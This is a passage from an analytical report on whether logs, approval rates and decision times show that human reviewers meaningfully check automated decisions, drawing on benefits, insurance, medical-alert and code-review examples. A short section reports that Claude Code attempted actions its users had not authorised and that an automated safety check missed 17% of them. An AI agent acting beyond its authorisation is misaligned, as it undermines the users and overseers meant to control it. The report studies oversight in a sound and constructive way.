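Regulators have been clearer about what they would reject than what they would accept. The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision, but the passage doesn't specify any fields. An earlier ICO statement, reproduced on the legal blog Data Protection Report as *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), came closer to a test. It warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its outputs. It also said reviewers should be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

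The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position in a March 2025 draft. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft would require human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. It is difficult to show from a single approval that a reviewer meets the second requirement. She may have approved because she found no reason to overrule the algorithm, or because she would never overrule it.

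The table applies the ICO's five criteria to the full log entry for the warehouse claim. The right-hand columns are an inference about what evidence an investigator could use, as the ICO hasn't published a list of such evidence.

| ICO criterion | What the entry contributes | What the investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Timely assessment | The reviewer decided before the refusal went out | Evidence that she assessed anything |
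| Influence on the outcome | The available choices, if the software saved the screen | Past overrides that changed the result |
| Discretion and authority | Her authorisation to approve refusals | Office policy, and how managers treat staff who override |
| Training | Nothing | Training records, and perhaps a test of her understanding |
| Relevant data considered | The letter was in the file and she didn't open it | Her own account, and any notes from before the decision |

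Most of the evidence in the last column comes from outside the decision log, and some of it concerns the organisation more than the reviewer. An office could collect the material on training and authority once and reuse it for thousands of cases. But it must establish for each case whether the reviewer considered the relevant data, and here the log entry is evidence against the office.

The largest recent penalty under Article 22 concerned an alleged absence of any reviewer, so it doesn't settle how much review is enough. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, explains in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in certain deactivations for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would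 appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Such a policy doesn't establish that anyone reviewed a given driver's account, but a complete decision log would at least show whether a person had acted before each deactivation.

Uncertainty about the test seems to have affected practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

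### Insurance denials in California and Arizona

Some American states have health insurance laws that directly address the reviewer's judgment. When a doctor asks an insurer to cover a treatment, software may recommend refusal because the treatment isn't medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. A licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues must make the decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

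SB 1120 specifies what the clinician must consider but doesn't require a log entry showing that she considered it. It does require insurers to describe the tool's use and oversight in their written policies and to keep the tool open to state inspection. Older California rules come closer to requiring a record of the decision, because a denial must state the clinical reasons and the notice to the treating provider must name the professional responsible.

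Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether a colleague or a computer. Arizona also requires the director to sign a written explanation when refusing prior authorisation (approval before treatment), and the insurer to keep copies for inspection.

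Unlike a bare approval, these records would give the patient a reason even when the clinician had simply agreed with the software, a case in which the Home Office's IPIC form doesn't require one. But neither state requires the insurer to log how long the clinician spent or which medical records she opened. A director who signed a well-written explanation drafted by the software would break Arizona's rule but leave much the same paperwork as one who had studied the file.

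### Which duty can an entry prove?

A log entry is good evidence of whether an office has met its legal duty to keep logs, because the entry is what the law requires. An inspector can check that it exists, that it contains the required fields and that the office has kept it for long enough.

A log can also disprove, or nearly disprove, that a reviewer exercised judgment. If her approval was logged after the refusal letter was issued, she could not have influenced the refusal. If she never opened a document on which the claim depended, the office will struggle to argue that her involvement was meaningful. Proving that she exercised judgment is harder, because she may have opened a document without weighing it. A regulator might reasonably accept a reason that draws on the file, along with proof of her training and authority, as evidence of judgment, but would still be inferring what she did.

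The full entry for the warehouse claim would badly damage any argument that the review was meaningful, while the original five-item entry contains nothing to contradict it. So a cautious lawyer might conclude that the office should record less.

The GDPR offers a partial answer. The CJEU notes that the organisation responsible for personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. On that basis, the office would have to show that R-112's involvement was meaningful, and the claimant wouldn't have to prove otherwise. A log with little detail would then count against the office. If a regulator instead accepts "approved, 10.43" as sufficient, the office is better off not recording whether anyone opened the letter.

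## What can approval and rejection rates show?

Even an office that logs only bare approvals can count them. Suppose the benefits office finds that its reviewers approved 97% of last month's 10,000 recommendations. That figure is compatible with the AI system being good, as the manager might conclude, and with nobody reading the files, as the warehouse claimant's lawyer might conclude.

### Two offices with the same approval rate

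Let p be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and f the false-override rate, the share of right recommendations that they reject. Then:

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

The log gives only the override rate, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. The table shows two versions of the benefits office, using illustrative figures. In version A, the system is good and the reviewers are careful. In version B, the system is wrong five times as often and the reviewers miss most of its errors.

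| Out of 10,000 recommendations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 (p = 3%) | 1,500 (p = 15%) |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers reject | 270 (c = 90%) | 204 (c = 13.6%) |
| Right recommendations that reviewers reject | 29 (f = 0.3%) | 94 (f = 1.1%) |
| Total overrides | 299 | 298 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers approve | 30 | 1,296 |

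The two offices differ by one override and 1,266 undetected mistakes. Watching the rate over time wouldn't solve the problem. If approvals rose from 94% to 97% after a software update, the system might have improved, or the reviewers might have grown tired or stopped rejecting good recommendations.

An approval rate is much more useful if someone has measured the error rate separately. Each override can catch at most one error, so the number of errors that get through is at least the total number of errors minus the number of overrides. A tool that only just met the nine-in-ten standard in Nevada's contract would make 1,000 errors in 10,000 recommendations. If reviewers approved 97% of those recommendations, they would override 300, so at least 700 errors would get through and the catch rate could be no higher than 30%. With an error rate of 3%, however, the same approval rate would be compatible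 with any catch rate from zero to 100%.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. Reviewers who tossed a coin for each case would override about half of all recommendations and catch about half of the errors.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many users approve reflexively, though it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

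That concession leaves the figure as ambiguous as the benefits office's. The contrast with plans doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because plans may need changing more often. Users with the same catch rate and false-override rate as version A's reviewers would reject 39% of plans if about 43% of plans were unsatisfactory. This is plausible, since a competent plan can still differ from what the user wanted. Anthropic's better evidence for its view is an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the catch rate used in version B. Anthropic published all these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

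The approval rate also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Such rules can change the approval rate by changing which prompts remain, even if users pay as much attention as before. Anthropic's earlier, undated post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%. The increase to 97% could reflect more tired users, safer commands or a different mix of prompts.

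Users can also supervise the agent by interrupting it, which a log of approvals would miss. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% rather than 5%.

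### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might override so rarely. She may have low sensitivity, meaning she has trouble telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or a high threshold, meaning she needs a lot of evidence of an error before she acts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for AI errors. A reviewer who opens the doctor's letter should have better sensitivity than one who reads only the summary. But two reviewers who read the letter and have the same doubts may still decide differently, because one will reject on a suspicion and the other wants proof.

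With c and f as above, the standard formulas are:

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

threshold = −½[z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. Version A's reviewers have a sensitivity of about 4.0 and a threshold of 0.7, while version B's have a sensitivity of 1.2 and a threshold of 1.7.

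Suppose B's manager tells the reviewers to override more. This would lower their threshold without improving their sensitivity. If they lowered it enough to catch half of the errors (750), the theory predicts that they would also reject about 12% of the correct recommendations (about 990). Most of the overrides would now be mistakes, though that might be acceptable if the errors are serious enough. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations, the office would have to improve the reviewers' sensitivity, perhaps by giving them more time or by mentioning medical letters in the summary.

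Leaning towards the recommendation can be rational. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a warning system should use a different threshold depending on whether the system has raised an alert. In version A, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 97 to 3. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence she sees is at least 32 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. In version B, the required ratio is about 6. B's reviewers behave as if it were about 7.5, so their threshold is nearly right if the mistakes are equally bad, and their main problem is poor sensitivity. If wrongly approving a recommendation is ten times as bad as a needless override, both required ratios should be a tenth as large, and B's reviewers are then far too reluctant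 to override.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence a person needs before deciding, without changing how often she is right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working alone, but accuracy did not differ significantly. In a benefits office, a similar shift could produce more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants, with the same total number of mistakes. The size of the effect may not carry over to caseworkers, because the participants were members of the public solving 20 puzzles and the study measured how well they spotted themes rather than AI errors.

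### Judging the overrides of drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. A doctor who keeps the original prescription overrides the alert. Researchers have often reviewed medical records to judge whether such overrides were appropriate.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The studies' raters considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Four results from the review show that the override rate poorly predicts whether the overrides were justified.

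| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Drug interactions, outpatients | 60.2% | 12.0% |

The intensive-care doctors dismissed nearly every dose alert, mostly with good reason. The two studies of drug interactions had almost the same override rate and covered the same years, 2009 to 2011, yet their raters judged the overrides very differently. The studies may have covered different alerts or used different standards. The primary-care study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so its 68.2% doesn't describe a typical doctor.

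Raters in the same study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. Some criteria accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, though it is good only if the doctor then monitors the patient.

Judging whether overrides were appropriate narrows the possible values of c and f but doesn't settle them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney-related alerts. Raters examined 289 of these overrides and judged 85 appropriate. If that sample was representative, doctors rightly dismissed about 950 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 2,270, which is at least 72% of the good alerts. The share of bad alerts they caught could be anywhere from 51% to 100%, depending on how many of the 899 accepted alerts were sound.

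*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* sampled both accepted and overridden alerts, and found that the log could also misrepresent what doctors had accepted. Many doctors who initially complied with an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Counting only the first response would have overestimated how often doctors followed the advice.

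Reasons are often missing from the logs too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of some 4.4 million alerts, and that 37.7% had no documented reason for the override. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, which probably explains some of the missing reasons.

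### When only one decision has a known outcome

An organisation could try to estimate its reviewers' error rate from later outcomes, but often it learns the outcome only if the reviewer decided one way. This is called the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. The bank can count the bad loans it approved but not the refused applicants who would have repaid.

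Only refused claimants at the benefits office have a reason to appeal, and the number of successful appeals depends on which of them do. Suppose half of the undetected errors in both versions of the office are wrongful refusals, 15 in A and 648 in B. An office with six successful appeals could be A, if 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and won, or B, if about 1% did.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tested the automated check that replaces permission prompts. Its engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something the user hadn't authorised. Anthropic says these came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them. The set excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, which may be harder or easier for the check to detect. It also can't be used to estimate how often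 employees overlook such actions.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty of testing a new system on old cases: the data come from the decision process the new system is meant to improve.

One partial remedy uses differences between reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers organisations that assign similar cases to different decision-makers more or less at random. A lenient loan officer accepts some applicants whom a cautious colleague would refuse, so the lenient officer's files contain outcomes for such applicants. This doesn't help with applicants whom every officer would refuse.

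Unrecorded information is another obstacle. A judge deciding on bail may notice something in court that isn't in the data, so the people she releases may differ from people with identical files whom she detains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of possible results. A single figure requires stronger assumptions, including that the recorded facts explain whose outcomes are missing. At the benefits office, that assumption would fail if phone calls that reviewers didn't log influenced their decisions.

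### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff would notice bad advice. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each report from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

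Staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after they had the tool, but with it they investigated more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The overall rate doesn't show this change, and on its own could suggest that staff ignored the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the rate stayed the same because the agency investigates as many cases as it has the resources for.

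The fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, so some of the scores on screen were wrong, but the researchers could recalculate the correct ones. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out. Staff screened in 66% of all cases with this label but only 57% of those where the label was a mistake, so they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels despite the extra step. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

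The hotline workers could still consult the original records, where the information was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe both helped. A reviewer who sees only the AI system's summary, or who has never decided a case without the system, might do worse.

A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the tool's intended output, which was itself only a prediction. Some families with a mistaken "mandatory" label may have needed a visit for other reasons. The researchers could see whether the agency offered services after an investigation, but not what an investigation would have found for families that staff screened out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that the decision can also affect the outcome. In this setting, a visit might prevent the harm the score predicted, making a justified investigation look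 unnecessary.

### When output doubles and the rates stay flat

A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

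The company's merge and reversal rates changed little while human review became less common, so a manager watching only those rates could have missed the decline. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% by the end.

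The share of pull requests approved without comment also stayed at about half, but the number of these approvals roughly tripled because the total number of pull requests did.

He and colleagues warn against treating the merge rate as a measure of quality, because a lenient or automated review lets changes through more easily. Reversals are better evidence, but they miss defects that nobody has found or that developers fix in some other way. The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though it couldn't rule out slower damage. The automated reviewers may also have caught what humans used to catch, or the earlier human reviews may not have caught much. The merge and reversal rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

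Company-wide rates can also hide differences between people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations and found that requests with traces of AI were less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

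The kidney alerts had a similar pattern. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts, and they overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for everyone else. The overall rate of 78.2% was not typical of either group. An investigator would still need to know whether the 40 were careless, tired of repeated warnings, or treating patients for whom the warnings were less useful.

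### Reading decision times

Decision times seem to avoid these problems, since a reviewer needs time to read. The warehouse claimant's case was open for 45 seconds, long enough to read about 190 words at 250 words a minute. If her doctor's letter ran to 400 words, the reviewer could not have read all of it in that session.

A reviewer who approves a recommendation in a few seconds may have read the file earlier. She might study it on Monday, wait for the employer's statement, and approve the recommendation on Wednesday. Other cases are easy, such as a claim that the claimant has since withdrawn. A short final session might therefore mean an easy case, prior reading or no reading. The log can help distinguish these explanations only if it includes earlier sessions and the documents opened in them.

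In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle on average. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds but were not significantly more accurate. For that task, a manager who ranked participants by speed would have learned little about their accuracy.

A quick decision can also mean that nobody reviewed the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source pull requests written by people working with AI closed faster than those written by people or AI alone, and that most closed without an explicit review. A project that measured only closing times might have mistaken this speed for efficiency.

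Long review times are also ambiguous. He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. These pull requests also received slightly more comments, which suggests that reviewers were engaging with them, but some of the delay could be time spent in a queue.

Reviewers may miss an error even when they visibly put in effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at detecting defects varied substantially. The participants were in a sense diligent, and a detailed activity log would have made them look that way.

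Times are more useful when an investigator compares them with the length and difficulty of the files. If R-112 takes 45 seconds whether a file has one page or thirty, she probably isn't reading the long ones. A single time may be enough if it is extremely short, as with the sign-offs in seconds that journalists reported at the US health insurer Cigna. If R-112 spends more time on longer files, she is probably reading at least some of them, though she may still misunderstand the rule about resigning on medical advice.

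## Do reviewers decide better when their decisions are logged?

Logging can improve decisions, but the gain seems to come from reviewers expecting questions about the log. Storing the record probably does little by itself. People who expect to explain a decision often take more care over it. How much this helps depends on who will ask, what they want to know, and whether reviewers know before deciding that they will be asked. If a manager looks only at whether reviewers approved or rejected, they may choose whichever answer makes them look more competent.

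Suppose R-112, the reviewer who handled the warehouse claim, knows that the software records her name with each click, but nobody has asked her about any of them in three years. In another office with the same software, a colleague picks one of each reviewer's cases every afternoon and asks the reviewer how she decided it. Only the second office gives its reviewers much reason to open the doctor's letter, although the two logs are identical.

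### When expecting questions helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed decades of experiments in which some participants expected to justify their judgments and others didn't. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made bias worse. People were most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, wanted to know how people had reached their decisions, was reasonably well informed and had a legitimate reason for asking.

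The timing of a reviewer's reason matters because people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. R-112 typed her reason at 16.50, six hours after her click, which was too late to improve the decision.

The audience's views matter because people who know what their audience wants can supply it. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Managers who felt accountable did not always emphasise the most accurate information and could instead favour what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Similarly, a benefits reviewer whose manager worries mainly about the queue may favour whichever decision keeps it moving.

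Thinking harder doesn't always improve decisions. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who were held accountable gave irrelevant details more weight, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. A later review of research on accountability at work, Hall (2015), lists other bad results, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

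### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied this question in the 1990s with simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a baseline experiment in which eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

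The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew the gauges were always accurate and the aid wasn't. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events than those without it, about 89 compared with 84.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students, but not others, that they would have to answer for a particular aspect of their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They missed fewer of the events that the automated aid failed to announce, and were less likely to follow its wrong instructions. Busy offices hold people accountable for accuracy less often than for speed, and a manager who checks only how fast reviewers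 work shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The effect was weaker among professionals. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, airline pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also know that a mistake can kill them, so being told they were accountable may have added little. Benefits reviewers face no such danger, so accountability might help them more.

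*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. The experiment is small, but its results fit the student results from 2000.

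### Tests with newer AI systems

More recent experiments with AI advice mostly study pressures similar to accountability, not accountability itself. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, varied how much online workers stood to lose from poor performance on an AI-assisted task. With more at stake, the workers used the AI's advice more appropriately and were better at discounting it when it was wrong. This is encouraging, but the workers were under financial pressure and didn't have to explain their decisions. A benefits reviewer doesn't usually lose pay when she approves a bad refusal.

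In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had forty people manage resources alongside an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. The study measured cooperation, so it doesn't show whether they would also have caught more of the agent's errors.

A closer test is under way in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial registered by researchers at IIMB. It asks participants to forecast product demand and separately varies their trust in an AI tool and their accountability for its errors. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027. The claim that accountability reduces automation bias in this kind of work will rest mainly on studies of students in simulators until someone repeats the 2000 experiment with a current AI system and realistic case files.

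### Process, outcome and the bare click

Process accountability means answering for how you decided. Someone questioning R-112 would ask what she read, which rule she applied and what might have changed her mind. Outcome accountability means answering for how the decision turned out, such as whether her refusal was upheld on appeal.

Lerner and Tetlock found that holding people accountable for how they decide, known as process accountability, was generally more likely to produce careful thinking than holding them accountable for the result. In one of the best-known experiments behind that view, Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), people had to decide whether to put more money into a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to keep backing their earlier choice than those who expected to be judged on the result. People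 judged on their method can safely admit that the evidence has changed, so they may have less reason to gamble on rescuing a bad result.

Outcomes also depend partly on luck, such as whether a claimant appeals with new evidence. But if an office judges only the process, a reviewer could follow every step and still be wrong most of the time without anyone finding out. An office would do well to ask about the process in each case and check outcomes across many cases.

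A log entry with only a name, a time and "approved" records an action but not the reasoning behind it or its result, so it doesn't support judging the reviewer on either. Economists have studied employers who judge people on their actions, and the effect can be worse than not observing those actions at all.

### Why a good reviewer might approve anyway

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat shows mathematically why letting an employer see everything an employee does can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an expert has private evidence about the right decision and wants her employer to think she is able. If the employer can see what she chose, she may ignore her evidence and choose what an able expert would be expected to choose.

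Suppose the AI system in the benefits office is right in 90% of cases, a good reviewer's own reading of the file is right in 95%, and a poor reviewer's is right in 60%. Assume also that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, that each reviewer follows her own reading, and that half of the reviewers are good, but the manager doesn't know which half.

| What the manager sees | Good reviewer, per 100 cases | Poor reviewer, per 100 cases | Chance that the reviewer is good |
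|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 42 | 25% |
| Approved | 86 | 58 | 60% |
| Rejected, and the AI was wrong | 9.5 | 6 | 61% |
| Rejected, and the AI was right | 4.5 | 36 | 11% |
| Approved, and the AI was right | 85.5 | 54 | 61% |
| Approved, and the AI was wrong | 0.5 | 4 | 11% |

A manager who sees only clicks would rightly conclude that a rejection probably came from a poor reviewer. Reviewers can work this out too, so those who care about their reputations have a reason to approve. But when a good reviewer disagrees with the system, she is right 68% of the time (9.5 cases out of 14), so if she approves everything, her errors double from 5 to 10 in every 100 cases.

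The poor reviewer, however, should approve every case. She is right only 14% of the time when she disagrees with the system, and approving everything would cut her errors from 40 in 100 to 10. The office gets 77.5% of cases right if all reviewers follow their own reading and 90% if they all approve everything, but in the second case it is paying for reviews that add nothing. It does best, at 92.5%, when the good reviewers use their own judgment and the poor ones defer to the system.

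Logging outcomes improves the incentives. In the last four rows of the table, the manager's opinion depends only on whether the reviewer was right, whichever button she pressed. A good reviewer who disagrees with the system would then do best to reject, and a poor one to approve. (The percentages would shift as reviewers adapted, because the manager would have to allow for that.)

In the illustration, reviewers know how good they are, but in Prat's main model they don't. Prat reports that giving experts some knowledge of their own ability weakens the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it.

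### When logging outcomes isn't enough

Prat's own example is more worrying, because the expert conforms even though the employer sees the outcome. In an office version of it, half of the recommendations are right and half are wrong. Good reviewers recognise every right recommendation but can only guess about wrong ones, and poor reviewers guess every time. Half of the reviewers are again good, but now none of them knows whether she is good or poor.

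Suppose everyone follows her own reading and the manager sees both the decision and the result. A reviewer who approves a right recommendation has a two-in-three chance of being good. A reviewer who rejects one is certainly poor, since a good reviewer never does. If the recommendation was wrong, the manager learns nothing, because everyone was guessing, and the chance stays at one in two. Approving therefore never looks worse than rejecting and sometimes looks better, so everyone approves, and the office is right only half the time.

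Now suppose the manager sees only whether each decision was right. A right decision raises the chance that the reviewer is good to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 40%. Reviewers do best to follow their own reading, which makes them right 62.5% of the time. The manager also learns something about who is good, which was impossible while everyone approved.

The problem arises in this example because good reviewers stand out only at confirming right recommendations. If they could also spot at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, every reviewer could again follow her own reading with the clicks visible. Showing clicks to managers is therefore riskiest in an office whose reviewers are much better at confirming right recommendations than at finding wrong ones, which could easily be true of reviewers who see only the AI system's own summary.

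Prat also considers employers who see outcomes only some of the time. The more often they see outcomes, the more of people's actions they can safely see, because fear of failure keeps people from conforming. The benefits office learns about outcomes mostly from appeals, which will almost never expose a reviewer who wrongly grants a claim, whatever the system recommended. Penalties can also give a reviewer incentives that have little to do with what is in the file. If appeals count against her, she has a reason to grant doubtful claims, and if rejecting the system's recommendations counts against her too, she has a reason to approve whatever it recommends.

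Prat cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues as possible evidence for the theory. It found that US pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension clients talk to their managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at annual returns. Prat says only that the result is consistent with the model, and the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

### Workers who rejected good advice

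Prat's experts do what they think an able person would do. If the audience admires people who trust their own judgment, a visible log could produce too many overrides. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found this in an experiment with 450 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labour marketplace.

Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After choosing a category, they saw the recommendation of an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to its answer if it differed from theirs. A human resources specialist would score them, and the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the freelancers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

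| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Visibility didn't make the freelancers more discerning. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the results of the workers whose switching was hidden, their accuracy dropped to almost exactly that of the visible group. In signal detection terms, the visible group had a lower threshold for overriding the AI but the same sensitivity.

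In Almog's model, a worker who wants only to be right should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If she expects each switch to hurt her standing with the evaluator, by an amount she values as much as λ in accuracy, she switches only when her confidence is below κ − λ. When her confidence is between those two values, she knowingly keeps the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

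The freelancers' fears seem to have been reasonable. Almog rehired some of them to score other workers' records, with pay that depended on how accurate those workers were. These raters took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. In the model, a penalty this large would lower the threshold from 85% confidence to about 49%. Workers changed their behaviour much less than that, perhaps because they didn't know how large the penalty would be.

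The penalty persisted even though the workers knew the specialist had been told to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. Almog also told half of the visible group that the specialist had been assured of their good record, but this made no difference. Workers could then choose a compliment for their public profile, and those who expected it to appear beside their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose one about confidence in their own judgment (25.8%, compared with 11.9%).

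In Almog's companion paper, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants relied less on the AI and did worse when they were observed, even though being observed had no effect on their pay or reputation.

These findings support Prat's remedy of showing the evaluator the outcomes and hiding the choices, but they don't show that visible logs always harm review. No freelancer working without help was more accurate than the AI, and their first answers were right only 55% of the time on average, so nearly all of them resembled the poor reviewer in the illustration. A caseworker who has a doctor's letter that the system ignored might do better if she overrode the system more often.

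### Judges who follow the algorithm before an election

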